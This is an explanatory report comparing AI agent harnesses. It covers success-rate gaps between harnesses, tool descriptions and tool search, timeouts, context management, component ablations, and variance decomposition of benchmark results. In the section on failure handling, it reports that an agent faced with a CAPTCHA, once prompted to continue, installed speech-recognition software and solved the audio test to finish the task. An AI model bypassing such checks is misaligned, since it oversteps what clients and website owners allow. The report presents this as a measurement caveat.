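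METR, an organization that evaluates what AI systems can do, compared AI companies' harnesses with its own general-purpose ones. It measured each agent's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the agent completes half the time. To judge the uncertainty, METR resampled the results many times and counted how often each harness had the longer time horizon. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's simple loop in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's harness in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

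These results may understate the value of company harnesses in ordinary use. People usually work interactively with Claude Code and Codex, while METR's agents worked alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more, although there was no user to reply. METR also used GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, a version that might work better in Codex.

### Why some gaps are large and others small

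Published gaps in a single model's success rate between harnesses range from zero to nearly 48 percentage points. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest, from Kapoor and colleagues' leaderboard. On a short version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded at 68% of tasks in one harness and 34% in another. GPT-5's success rate fell from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini's fell by almost 48 points.

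That comparison was between SWE-Agent, a harness designed for editing code, and a generalist harness that Kapoor and colleagues wrote for several kinds of benchmark. Such gaps show how much worse a model can do without a specialized harness, but not how much a client should expect to gain or lose by switching between two good coding products.

A faulty connection between harness and benchmark can produce an equally large gap. Liu and Han cite an earlier study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. In Li and colleagues' study, errors from the model's provider cut short 25 of Kimi's 62 runs in PI on Terminal-Bench 4. Li and colleagues counted these runs as failures because a sturdier harness might have recovered, but some of Kimi's low score may be due to the errors rather than to how well PI suits it.

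A harness can also do so much of a task that the choice of model barely affects the score. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, studied a benchmark in which agents download trade records from an unreliable service. In its standard harness, ordinary software retries failed requests, removes duplicates and submits the results. Two leading models each scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. When the researchers gave these jobs to the model and graded the accuracy of the submitted records, the average scores of eight models ranged from 0 to 97.4. Seven of the models had submitted identical records when they ran one task in the standard harness, so changing the grading alone would not have separated them.

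By contrast, small gaps tend to come from comparisons of mature harnesses under similar conditions. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three popular coding harnesses on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro.

| Model | Goose | OpenCode | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48% | 50% | 50% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 38% | 46% | 46% |

The same model's success rate differs by 0 to 8 points between harnesses, while the gaps between models range from 4 to 10 points. Vats and Golev gave all three harnesses nearly the same instructions, which removed one way harnesses normally differ. Token use per solved task varied far more than the success rate, with OpenCode using about 40 times as many tokens as Goose.

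In a separate test, *The Double Measurement Confound* ran three models in the four harnesses that come with τ-bench. Changing the harness altered one model's success rate by up to 26.7 percentage points, and GPT-4o tied Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one harness but came last in another. However, each combination ran only 15 tasks, once each, so a difference of 26.7 points is only four tasks. The paper reports no statistically significant differences and treats the results as rough estimates.

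The sample of fifty tasks is also small. The 95% interval for Vats and Golev's largest gap, the 8 points between Goose and OpenCode, runs from 0 to 18 points, so their results are compatible with no effect or with a large one.

The gap between harnesses can depend on the tasks. Liu and Han found that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did 14 points better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, but less than 2 points better on 445 easier ones. Difficult tasks often take more steps, so differences between harnesses have more chances to affect the result. But long tasks don't always produce large gaps. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested three models on long projects in AI research and development, each in three harness settings. The models ranked in the same order in every setting. When each agent kept the best of three attempts, no model's score changed by more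 than 0.035 from one setting to another.

In Harness-Bench, models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses (rank correlation −0.76, or −0.67 without Qwen), possibly because strong models can work around awkward tools. But the pattern disappeared for fully completed tasks, where the correlation was +0.16.

The results of *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) went against a prediction, made before data collection, that stronger models would be less sensitive to the harness. The study ran five models in three harnesses, with three attempts at each of 139 GAIA questions. One harness was a simple loop, and the other two added a separate planning step. On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst harness was 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three Anthropic models, but only 6 points for GPT-5.5.

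The 28-point gap excludes runs affected by a software defect, which occurred mostly in the two planning harnesses. Counting those runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. Excluding them could exaggerate the gap if the defect was more common on harder questions. The simple loop also had a different web tool from the other two harnesses, so the planning step may not be the cause. The harness made a substantial difference to Claude's results, but the size and cause of that difference are uncertain.

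A weak model can also appear insensitive to the harness because it fails almost every task in any harness. On Terminal-Bench 4, Claude's success rate varied by 27 points across the four shared harnesses and DeepSeek V4 Pro's by only 6, but both gaps are about 1.1 or 1.2 in log-odds. The log-odds gap for DeepSeek is a rough estimate because the model succeeded only twice in its worst harness and six times in its best.

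### Comparing a swap with a rerun

Most of these studies ran each combination once, so they can't separate the effect of the harness from chance variation between identical runs. In Harness-Bench, for example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro fully completed 25 tasks only in Codex and 31 only in OpenCode, and many of those 56 differences could be due to chance.

Liu and Han measured this directly. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated many of the runs without changing anything. They then counted the tasks that changed between success and failure. On the 45 hardest tasks, the median results were:

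| What changed between the two runs | Tasks with a different result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13% |
| The harness | 13% |
| The model | 26% |

Changing the harness altered about as many results as rerunning the same agent, while changing the model altered twice as many. A model also tended to edit the same files whichever harness it ran in.

No harness was best overall. On the larger set of easier tasks, which four models attempted, the average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent was only 0.2 points, even though one sends about 20 times as much introductory text as the other. In eight of the twelve comparisons between two harnesses running the same model, the results ruled out a difference of more than 5 points.

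Qwen3.8-27B was a clear exception in the remaining comparisons. It did 8 to 9 points worse in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses, apparently because OpenCode didn't prompt the model to continue when a response exceeded the length limit. But OpenCode had the largest lead with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, so a harness that works badly with one model may not work badly with another.

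The repeated runs also show that a single comparison can mislead. On the easier tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's success rates in the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of one another in the first pass. In the second pass, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, which was statistically significant on its own. Over both passes combined, the difference was 1.8 points and not significant.

Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks detects a real difference of 13 points only about half the time. With 445 tasks, it has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 points. Many published gains from better harnesses are smaller than 13 points, and some are smaller than 5.

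These results are the best evidence on switching between good coding harnesses, but they cover a narrow range of work. Liu and Han tested spreadsheet editing and data analysis with only one model, and again found that no harness was consistently best. Their findings don't rule out the large gaps on Terminal-Bench 4, which used different tasks and harnesses. Repeating Li and colleagues' runs would show how much of those gaps persists.

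### The case for disclosing the harness

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* argues against comparing models by their scores on long tasks unless the testers say which harness they used. The paper says a valid comparison would either run every model in one specified harness or use a crossed design, which runs each model in each harness. It also makes the stronger claim that the harness often matters at least as much as the choice among leading models of similar ability.

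On SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult coding tasks, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in one standard harness, while Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points by moving from that harness to Claude Code. But that gain comes from one model and one change of harness, and other models might gain less.

The paper states that a crossed experiment could refute the claim if results varied more between models than between harnesses. In Harness-Bench, the two spreads are about equal for the eight strongest models. Liu and Han cite another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, where scores spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses with one model, and 16.8 points across twelve models in one harness. Terminal-Bench 4 also shows larger differences between models than between harnesses. These benchmarks include weaker models, which the claim excludes. But the more closely matched the models are, the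 less the choice among them can matter, so part of the claim follows from that exclusion.

On Terminal-Bench 4, the choice of model affects scores more than the choice of harness overall. Reports should still disclose the harness, because a buyer choosing between Claude and Astra needs to know which harness produced each model's score.

A reputation system has to decide how much of the disclosed detail to record. Liu and Han report that popular harnesses release more than two new versions a day. If every version started a new record, most records would contain too few jobs to be useful. The available evidence suggests that most updates have little effect on success. In one study they cite, 35 consecutive releases of a harness brought no significant improvement with the same model. In their own test, Claude Opus 5 solved almost the same number of the 45 hardest tasks in a year-old version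 of Claude Code as in the current one. A marketplace could therefore keep one record across routine updates and start another when an agent moves to a different harness, as long as it watches for the occasional update that breaks something.

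## Which parts of the tool setup make the difference

A harness that lowers a model's success rate may have a misleading tool description, a missing time limit or some other fault. Developers can identify the fault from experiments that change one part at a time, but not from comparisons of whole harnesses. Most of these experiments concern tool calls, the requests a model makes to look things up, edit files or run commands.

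### The steps of a tool call

Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent when booking K7Q2 departs.

| Step | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The harness lists the available tools in the model's input | get_booking: finds a booking, needs booking_code | The description is misleading, or the list is too long |
| The model writes a call | get_booking, with booking_code K7Q2 | The model picks the wrong tool, omits a value or calls no tool |
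| The harness parses the call and runs it | The software queries the database | The harness rejects the call, or the query never finishes |
| The result or an error message returns | Friday, 2 PM | The message is missing, unclear or in an unfamiliar format |
| The harness adds the result to the history, then calls the model again or stops | The model tells the customer the time | The history outgrows the model's limit, or the run stops too early |

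Here booking_code is a *parameter*, a blank that the model has to fill in. The formal list of a tool's parameters is its *schema*.

### Descriptions and the choice of tool

In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026), five models chose among tools with similar functions. A tool's schema had the largest and most consistent effect on whether models chose it. They preferred tools that listed each parameter as a separate field at the top level, and were also more likely to choose a tool if its description explained the parameters. A tool's name had less effect, often less than its position in the list. The experiment ended with the choice of tool, so it doesn't show how many tasks would have failed.

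A tool's description can also affect whether a model uses it at all. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) gave small models three descriptions of the same tool. On problems about graphs, Phi-4 called the tool in 45%, 92% or 77% of runs depending on the description, while Llama 3.1 8B stayed between 79% and 87%. The wording of the request could matter even more. Qwen2.5 72B's call rate differed by 99 percentage points between wordings that ended with different instructions about the answer's format. The difference disappeared when all the wordings ended with the same sentence.

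Agents often find tools in public directories, where each provider writes its own description. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested whether praise such as "world-class" changes which tool a model picks. All five models in its first experiment favoured sales language over a neutral description. With heavy praise, one model picked a tool whose numeric limit was too small for the job 51% of the time, up from 16%. An agent's success rate could therefore fall because a provider rewrote its tool's description. Praise never made that model more likely to pick a tool with the wrong coverage. A warning in the agent's instructions changed the behaviour of only one model in five.

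Better tool descriptions can also raise success. *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 with five sets of descriptions. On one group of multi-step tasks, the model completed 41% to 64% of subtasks, depending on the set. On one group of single-step tasks, which involve fewer calls, the range was only 67% to 76%.

### Long lists and tool search

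Tool descriptions take up space in the model's input. According to *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026), describing 120 tools for managing cloud networks takes more than 166,000 tokens for some models. As the number of tools grew, the tested model more often picked the wrong tool or wrote a malformed call. The share of cases in which it called no tool rose from 8% to 19%.

Other tests also found that agents do worse as the list of tools grows, but the size of the drop varies. In *HumanMCP* (2026), Gemini 2.0 Flash picked the right tool 98.4% of the time from a list of 10 and 88.2% from a list of 100, and accuracy fell by about as much for the other small models. *MCPAgentBench* (2025) found only a slight decline for three larger models, one of which improved slightly between 10 and 20 tools. In *ComplexMCP* (2026), success rates fell for several of the four models as the researchers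 added irrelevant tools. None of these tests included the leading models of late 2026.

A longer list of tools can help if the new tools are useful. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) gave specialised tools to agents that otherwise worked by clicking and typing on a screen, and most models became more accurate and needed fewer steps.

An agent can't be given a full list of its tools when there are too many. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) has more than 18,000, so its agent starts with one function that searches for tools and another that runs the tools found. This keeps the list short but adds a search step to every new call.

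In *MedicalHarness*, Wang and colleagues measured how much that step hurt performance. They built MH-Lab, a simple harness that let them switch off one component without changing the rest. Two models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and GPT-OSS-120B, attempted 107 medical tasks three times each. When the researchers hid the tools behind a search, the models had to find a tool and then pass its name to the function tool_call. They usually found the tool but called it directly, so the harness rejected the call.

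On tasks that required clinical calculations, this happened in 95 of Qwen's 96 runs, with an average of 18 rejected calls per run. Qwen used three times as many tokens and got the same score. But the search step lowered Qwen's success by 14 percentage points on questions about long patient histories, and GPT-OSS's by 15 points on tasks in a web browser.

Hermes, a harness in public use, has a similar search function. With it turned off, Qwen completed six of 12 browser tasks instead of two. GPT-OSS used the browser in all 24 of its tasks instead of three, but still completed none, so access to the right tool was only part of its problem. Wang and colleagues recommend letting the model call a tool directly after finding it, as Claude Code does.

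### When errors don't come back

In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li and colleagues looked for the causes of the large gaps between harnesses. They compared ten pairs of runs in which the same model attempted the same task in OpenHands and in PI, and recorded how the agent responded to each of 192 signs of failure. In 180 cases, the model responded without a prompt from the harness. It fixed the problem in 116 of the 133 cases where it diagnosed the fault or made a targeted repair. The models could therefore usually recover from an error if the harness returned a usable message about it.

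PI sometimes returned nothing because its shell, the tool that runs commands, has no default time limit. A command that never finishes can block the agent until the task's deadline, which happened in 34 runs on two benchmarks. In one run, Kimi K3 had to move text in an image using the editing program GIMP. Its script omitted the command to quit, so GIMP kept waiting for input and the run ended after 40 minutes with no image.

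In openJiuwen, Kimi made the same mistake on the same task. That harness stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. Kimi then identified the missing command, checked the image and finished successfully in 11 minutes. Kimi was partly lucky, because the stuck script had already saved the image.

OpenHands ends a run if the agent repeats the same failing action several times. This saves money when an agent is stuck, but it can discard a nearly finished task. The rule ended 55 runs, and only one earned any credit. In 48 of the 55, Kimi had repeatedly tried to edit a file without including the new content. Kimi avoided this error in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files.

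GPT-6 Astra needed less of this help. It set its own time limit on 56% to 67% of its shell commands in PI, and it scored best with PI's minimal design on two of the three benchmarks. Kimi scored best on all three with openJiuwen, which gives the model more help. Besides limiting commands, openJiuwen prompts a model to continue when a response hits the length limit, whereas PI ends the run. Of the 100 runs that openJiuwen resumed this way across the study, 48 went on to earn some credit.

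Asking an agent to continue can also raise its score for the wrong reason. On one task, Astra encountered a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to block automated visitors. In three harnesses, it stopped and asked the user to solve the test. Two of them ended the run there, with a score of zero. The third, openJiuwen, twice sent its standard message to continue. Astra then installed speech-recognition software, solved the audio version and completed the task, although a client who forbids agents to bypass such checks would have preferred it to stop.

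These comparisons explain individual runs well, but Li and colleagues examined too few pairs to say how much of each gap in success comes from time limits, stopping rules or anything else.

### Failing the task or failing to deliver

Some agents stop normally with a wrong answer, and others do good work that never reaches the client. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang and colleagues separate the two with a *valid completion rate*:

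valid completion rate = share of runs that end normally and leave a result the grading software can read

The result doesn't have to be correct. The table shows how Kimi K2.7 did on ClawMark, a benchmark of office projects that last several simulated days. Each harness ran 100 tasks four times, and the scoring gave partial credit.

| Harness | Valid completion rate | Average score |
|---|---|---|
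| Codex | 100% | 12.0 |
| Pi | 99% | 11.9 |
| OpenCode | 88% | 70.4 |
| DeepAgents | 53% | 58.7 |

In Codex, the agent always finished properly but did the work badly. In DeepAgents, almost half the runs ended abnormally or without a readable result, but the average score was 58.7 points, nearly five times as high as in Codex. Runs without a valid completion contributed 17 of those points because the grader gave credit for work already done.

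MiniMax M3 had the opposite problem to Kimi when it ran in Codex on AgentSkillOS, a benchmark in which agents choose skills and hand over finished files. Just over a third of its runs were valid completions. Those averaged about 95, but the average over all runs was 36. MiniMax's developer should first fix how runs end and hand over their files, while Kimi's developer should look at how the agent does the work.

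Whether a model gives an answer at all also explains many of the gaps between harnesses in *MedicalHarness*. On the calculations and patient-history questions, changing the harness altered how often a model answered by up to 54 percentage points. When Wang and colleagues compared scores only on questions that the model had answered in every harness, the best and worst harnesses differed by just 2 to 6 points in eight of ten comparisons.

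A reminder can help when the agent has found the answer but hasn't submitted it. When the harness ZeroClaw reminded Qwen that its answer file was missing, Qwen's success rate on patient-history questions rose from 42% to 51%. In a similar test in Hermes, GPT-OSS submitted four more answers after the reminder, but all four were wrong.

### When the tools change around an agent

A client can keep the same agent while the services it uses change or break. Rabanser and colleagues tested this with two ratios, built like the one for paraphrased requests:

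environment robustness = success with changed tool formats / success with original formats

fault robustness = success with tool failures / success without them

The environment test on airline tasks changed the field flight_number to flightNumber and a departure time of 14:00:00 to 2:00 PM, wrapped the database's whole response in an extra layer, and renamed the parameters the agent had to fill in. In the fault test, tools timed out, refused connections, reported server errors, or returned incomplete, malformed or empty responses.

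Most agents scored close to 1 on both ratios, but the tests were mild. The agent saw the new parameter names in the tool descriptions and only had to copy them, and the software translated them back before running the call. An agent with saved scripts or instructions that used the old names would struggle more. Rabanser and colleagues caution that they didn't test larger changes, such as a new version of a service or a reorganised database.

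The fault test was milder than its settings suggest. It selected 20% of calls for a fault, but the published pseudocode retries each one up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail in only 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of cases, so the agent would see a fault in about 2% of its calls. Even an agent that gave up at the first visible fault would have a ratio of about 0.81 if it made ten calls per run, and 0.65 if it made 20. Ratios near 1 therefore suggest that agents usually cope with an occasional fault, but they don't show whether agents would cope with a service that fails repeatedly. In *ComplexMCP*, some models abandoned tasks too early after temporary tool errors.

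### Running out of room

Every tool result lengthens the history the model has to read, and a model can read only a limited number of tokens at once. When the history gets too long, many harnesses replace older parts with a summary or delete old tool results, which is called *context management*.

With MH-Lab's limit of about 65,000 tokens, switching off context management lowered success on browser tasks from 44% to about 5% for Qwen and from 18% to about 1% for GPT-OSS. The history exceeded the limit in 67 of Qwen's 72 runs and 48 of GPT-OSS's 65. On the calculation tasks, where histories stayed short, neither model's score changed by more than a point.

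Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, tested four models with different context limits on SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, context management raised the success rate by an average of 35.7 percentage points with a limit of 32,000 tokens, 15.9 with 64,000, 5.5 with 96,000 and 2.7 with 128,000. Without context management, 79% of runs exceeded the smallest limit and 9% exceeded the largest.

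Using some method of shortening mattered much more than which one. Fan and colleagues also let agents retrieve deleted tool results, but the agents rarely did so. Success was higher with this option in 15 comparisons, lower in 14 and equal in three.

When Wang and colleagues ran commercial and open-source harnesses with their usual, larger limits, summarization occurred in only 2% to 5% of runs. Switching it off could affect only those runs, so a test on ordinary tasks might wrongly suggest that summarization has no value.

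### When adding a component lowers success

Removing one component at a time shows what each contributes to the complete harness, but not whether a smaller combination would work better. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five components: planning instructions, tool access, a memory of earlier steps, instructions to reason in a set format, and reflection, which asks the model to review its work.

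The table shows some results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, on 100 school mathematics problems.

| Components | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Tools | 22% |
| Tools, reflection | 33% |
| Tools, reflection, reasoning | 43% |
| Tools, reflection, reasoning, memory | 42% |
| All five | 24% |

Adding planning to the other four components lowered success by 18 points. The agent could take only four steps per problem, so a plan may have been of little use.

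On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, the same model did best with tools alone. Averaged over ten repetitions, it scored 0.233 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how well the words of an answer match the reference. With all five components, it scored 0.177.

Liu also calculated each component's Shapley value, which is the average change in score from adding that component, taken over every order in which a developer could add the five components. On HotpotQA, tools raised the score by 0.177 and planning lowered it by 0.029. A sum of five separate effects, one for each component, explained 92% of the variance among the 32 average scores. So for one model on one kind of task, a developer could predict most results from each component's separate effect.

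However, the effect of each component varied with the model. On HotpotQA, adding reflection to a setup with tools lowered the 8B model's score by 0.072 in one set of runs but raised the larger Llama 3.1 70B's by the same amount. This reversal is less certain than it looks, because the 8B model's loss shrank to 0.040 over ten repetitions and the 70B model's gain comes from a single set of runs. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the tested combinations scored between 0.395 and 0.398, so the extra components made almost no difference.

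Liu reports that in all six pairings of a model and a benchmark, some smaller combination of components matched or beat the full set, though the best score among many combinations will be partly due to luck. The ten repetitions on HotpotQA are better evidence that extra components can hurt performance, at least with a small model.

### Effects that hold and effects that reverse

Fan and colleagues tested planning and tool sets on newer models, including three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3. The planning component gave the agent a written plan that it could update and that reappeared at every step. They compared a full tool set, which had separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, with a command line alone. The table shows the change in success rate in percentage points.

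| Model | Adding a plan, SWE-bench Verified | Adding a plan, Terminal-Bench | Full tools instead of command line, SWE-bench Verified | Full tools instead of command line, Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | +11.6 | +4.5 | +15.0 | +10.1 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | −2.6 | 0.0 | +1.6 | +4.5 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | −2.0 | −1.1 | −3.6 | −5.6 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | −0.4 | −2.2 | +23.2 | −6.7 |

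The smallest model clearly benefited from a plan. Without one, 69% of its SWE-bench runs ended before it had edited any file, compared with 28% with a plan. The 550B model and Mistral did slightly worse with a plan, possibly by chance, but the plan cut the cost of SWE-bench tasks by about 30% because the agents did less repeated checking.

On SWE-bench Verified, the full tool set helped the 30B model but hurt the 550B model, and both effects were statistically significant. When the 30B model had only a command line, it kept calling tools that no longer existed, which ended 66% of its Terminal-Bench runs. The 550B model could combine several operations in one command, so separate tools mostly added steps. Mistral's large gain on SWE-bench Verified was also significant, but its loss on Terminal-Bench was only six tasks and could be chance.

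Planning gave mixed results in MH-Lab too. Removing the plan lowered GPT-OSS's success on browser tasks by 18 points, and its typical run shrank from about 176 steps to 63. Qwen's success on those tasks didn't change. On the calculation tasks, Qwen failed to submit a valid answer in 47 of 96 runs without a plan, up from 24 with a plan, but its average score fell by only 2 points.

Context management had the most consistent effect, helping all six models in the two studies when long tasks met a tight context limit. Irrelevant tools usually lowered success, by amounts that varied with the model. Planning, reflection and specialised tools make up for weaknesses that only some models have, so they can help one agent and slow down or harm another. If a developer halves an agent's context limit, a marketplace operator can expect more failures on long jobs unless the harness shortens the history.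 After a developer adds a planning tool, the operator needs new results from that agent to know whether its success rate has gone up or down.

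## Variation within agents compared with differences between agents

Experiments that change only the task, the wording or the harness can't easily show which matters most for an agent's results, because they measure different things. The share of variation that *Brittlebench* attributes to prompt wording describes single answers from one model, while the gaps in Harness-Bench are between averages over hundreds of tasks. A fair comparison needs data in which several factors vary together, and a method for dividing the variation among them.

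*Variance decomposition* is such a method. Suppose two models run in two harnesses, with these made-up success rates.

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Model B | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Average | 55% | 45% | 50% |

Model A is 10 points above the overall average and model B is 10 below. Harness 1 is 5 points above the average and harness 2 is 5 below. Adding these main effects to the average gives 65% for A in harness 1, but A scores 70% there, so the interaction is +5 points. In each of the other combinations it is either +5 or −5. Averaging the squared effects gives a variance of 100 for the model, 25 for the harness and 25 for the interaction, for a total of 150. The model accounts for two thirds of the variance, and the harness and the interaction for a sixth each. If every combination is run several times, differences between the repeated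 runs add a fourth component to the variance.

Shares of variance are based on squared effects, which makes large effects look even larger. The model's effect in percentage points is only twice the harness's, but its share of the variance is four times as large.

### Five models in five harnesses

For *MedicalHarness*, Wang and colleagues tested five fairly small open-weight models in each of five harnesses, including Codex and Claude Code. They ran every combination three times on each of 107 medical tasks, for a total of 8,025 runs. Within each of four task groups, they averaged an agent's scores over all the tasks in one repetition, then decomposed the variance of those averages.

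| Source of variance | Clinical calculations | Patient histories | Data workflows | Browser tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 73% | 47% | 36% | 73% | 58% |
| Harness | 5% | 25% | 10% | 10% | 12% |
| Interaction | 10% | 14% | 14% | 9% | 12% |
| Repeated runs | 12% | 13% | 40% | 8% | 18% |

The model mattered more than the harness in every group. The share of variation that came from repeated runs was largest in the data workflows, where agents rarely succeeded and a few lucky runs could change an average considerably.

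About half of the 12% of variation attributed to the interaction between model and harness is probably due to chance. Even if every harness suited every model equally well, luck would make some combinations appear better matched than others. In the standard analysis of variance, the interaction has 16 degrees of freedom and repeated runs have 50, so chance should add about 16/50 of the repeated-run share to the interaction's share. This is 6 percentage points on average and 13 for the data workflows, where it accounts for nearly the whole interaction.

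The evidence for matching harnesses to models is weak. The best harness differed between models, but it was clearly better than the runner-up in only two of the 20 combinations of model and task group. In both, the best harness was Claude Code and the model was GPT-OSS-120B.

Task difficulty doesn't contribute to any of these shares. Every agent attempted the same tasks, so a hard task lowered all the averages in its group, and Wang and colleagues analysed each group separately. The 58% therefore describes differences between average scores and doesn't mean that the choice of model explains 58% of the variation in whether a single run succeeds.

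### What counts as signal

The same variation can be useful information for one purpose and noise for another. In the 1960s, the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed *generalizability theory* to deal with this problem in tests of people. If a strict grader marks every student's essay, all the scores are lower but the ranking stays the same. A grader who dislikes one student's style changes the ranking. Strictness does matter if only some students get the strict grader, or if students need a fixed score to pass.

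A client buying a complete agent benefits if its model and harness work unusually well together, so that advantage is part of the signal. For a researcher who wants to rank models whatever harness they run in, the same advantage is noise, because it could disappear in another harness. Generalizability theory therefore asks what a ranking is of, and over which conditions it should hold, before calculating

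reliability = signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance)

Reliability is 1 when a ranking contains no noise and 0 when it contains nothing else.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, apply this to agent benchmarks. For n tasks and h harnesses on one benchmark, their formulas are

reliability for models = M / (M + TM/n + MH/h + R/(n × h))

reliability for complete agents = (M + H + MH) / (M + H + MH + (TM + TH + R)/n)

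M and H are the variances of the main effects of model and harness. MH is the variance of their interaction, TM and TH are the variances of the model-task and harness-task interactions, and R is the remaining variance, which includes chance. Both formulas omit task difficulty because it shifts every agent's score equally when all agents do the same tasks. The first formula omits the harness's main effect for the same reason, provided that every model runs in the same harnesses.

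In a made-up example, the variances are 0.5 for H, 3.3 for R and 1 for each of the others. With 100 tasks and two harnesses, reliability is 0.98 for complete agents but only 0.66 for models. The results are the same in both cases, but MH is part of the signal for complete agents and part of the noise for models.

### Single runs on nine benchmarks

Hardy and colleagues analysed 29,923 runs from Kapoor and colleagues' Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The runs cover 54 models, 13 harnesses and 1,117 tasks from nine benchmarks. A model with two settings for how long it reasons counts as two models.

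Each run either succeeded or failed, so the researchers worked in log-odds and estimated a standard deviation for every main effect and interaction. Squaring these gives the variances. In this kind of analysis, the chance element of a single pass or fail has a fixed variance of π²/3, or about 3.29. The approximate shares below are of the total variance, including this chance element.

| Source of variance | Variance | Share |
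|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 6.00 | 31% |
| Task within a benchmark | 5.81 | 30% |
| Model | 0.61 | 3% |
| Interactions involving the model | 1.48 | 8% |
| Harness | 0.62 | 3% |
| Interactions of harness with benchmark or task | 1.54 | 8% |
| Remaining variance | 3.29 | 17% |

The figures are approximate because each standard deviation is an average over a range of plausible values. Hardy and colleagues take that range into account and report almost the same shares: 3.2% for the model, 29.9% for the benchmark and 29.7% for the task.

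The benchmark and the task together account for 61% of the variance. If a typical model has a 50% chance of success on an average task, it has a 92% chance on a task one standard deviation easier and an 8% chance on a task one standard deviation harder. A model one standard deviation better than typical has a 69% chance on the same average task.

Together, the interactions involving the model have about 2.4 times the variance of its main effect. The largest, between model and task, has a standard deviation of 0.88, compared with 0.78 for the main effect, so a model's fit to a particular task matters slightly more than its general ability. If two models drawn at random from the leaderboard run in the same harness on a random task, the one with higher general ability has the better chance of success only about 68% of the time, assuming the effects are normally distributed.

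The next table divides the same variance for each choice of rated party.

| Part of the variance | Rating models | Rating complete agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average differences between rated parties | 3% | 7% |
| Strengths and weaknesses particular to one party | 8% | 15% |
| Difficulty that all parties share | 61% | 61% |
| Harness effects that all models share | 11% | – |
| Remaining variance | 17% | 17% |

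For complete agents, variation within one agent is about 13 times as large as the average differences between agents. Most of it comes from difficulty that all the agents share, which doesn't affect which agent is best. The part that isn't shared can affect this, and it makes up 15% of the total variation, about twice the 7% that comes from average differences between agents.

Most of the difference between these shares and those in *MedicalHarness*, where the model accounted for 58%, comes from averaging. Each *MedicalHarness* score is an average over about 27 tasks from one group. Applying the same averaging to Hardy and colleagues' estimates removes the variance from benchmark and task difficulty and divides the chance variance by 27. The model's share then rises from 3% to about 35%, with 44% for the harness, 17% for their interaction and 5% for chance.

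The harness still accounts for a larger share of the variation on the leaderboard than in *MedicalHarness*, probably because the leaderboard usually compares a specialised harness with a general one, while *MedicalHarness* compares five general-purpose products. The leaderboard's harness effects are also much less certain.

Some harness effects don't appear in average scores. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that the interaction between harness and task is larger than the one between model and task. For example, a harness that can't open spreadsheets would fail spreadsheet tasks with any model, but higher scores on other tasks could offset those failures in the average. Liu and Han, by contrast, found that changing the harness altered about as many results as rerunning the same agent. They compared three mature coding harnesses on similar work, so the leaderboard's wider variety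 of harnesses and tasks could explain why the findings differ.

### Rankings of agents and rankings of models

For each benchmark, Hardy and colleagues estimated how reliably it ranks complete agents and how reliably it ranks models.

| Benchmark | Kind of work | Harnesses | Complete agents | Models | Models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproducing published research | 3 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
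| SciCode | Scientific programming | 3 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | Scientific data analysis | 2 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| τ-bench airline | Customer service | 3 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixing reported bugs | 2 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | Programming contests | 2 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | Questions that need research and tools | 2 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
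| AssistantBench | Time-consuming web searches | 2 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online-Mind2Web | Tasks on live websites | 2 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

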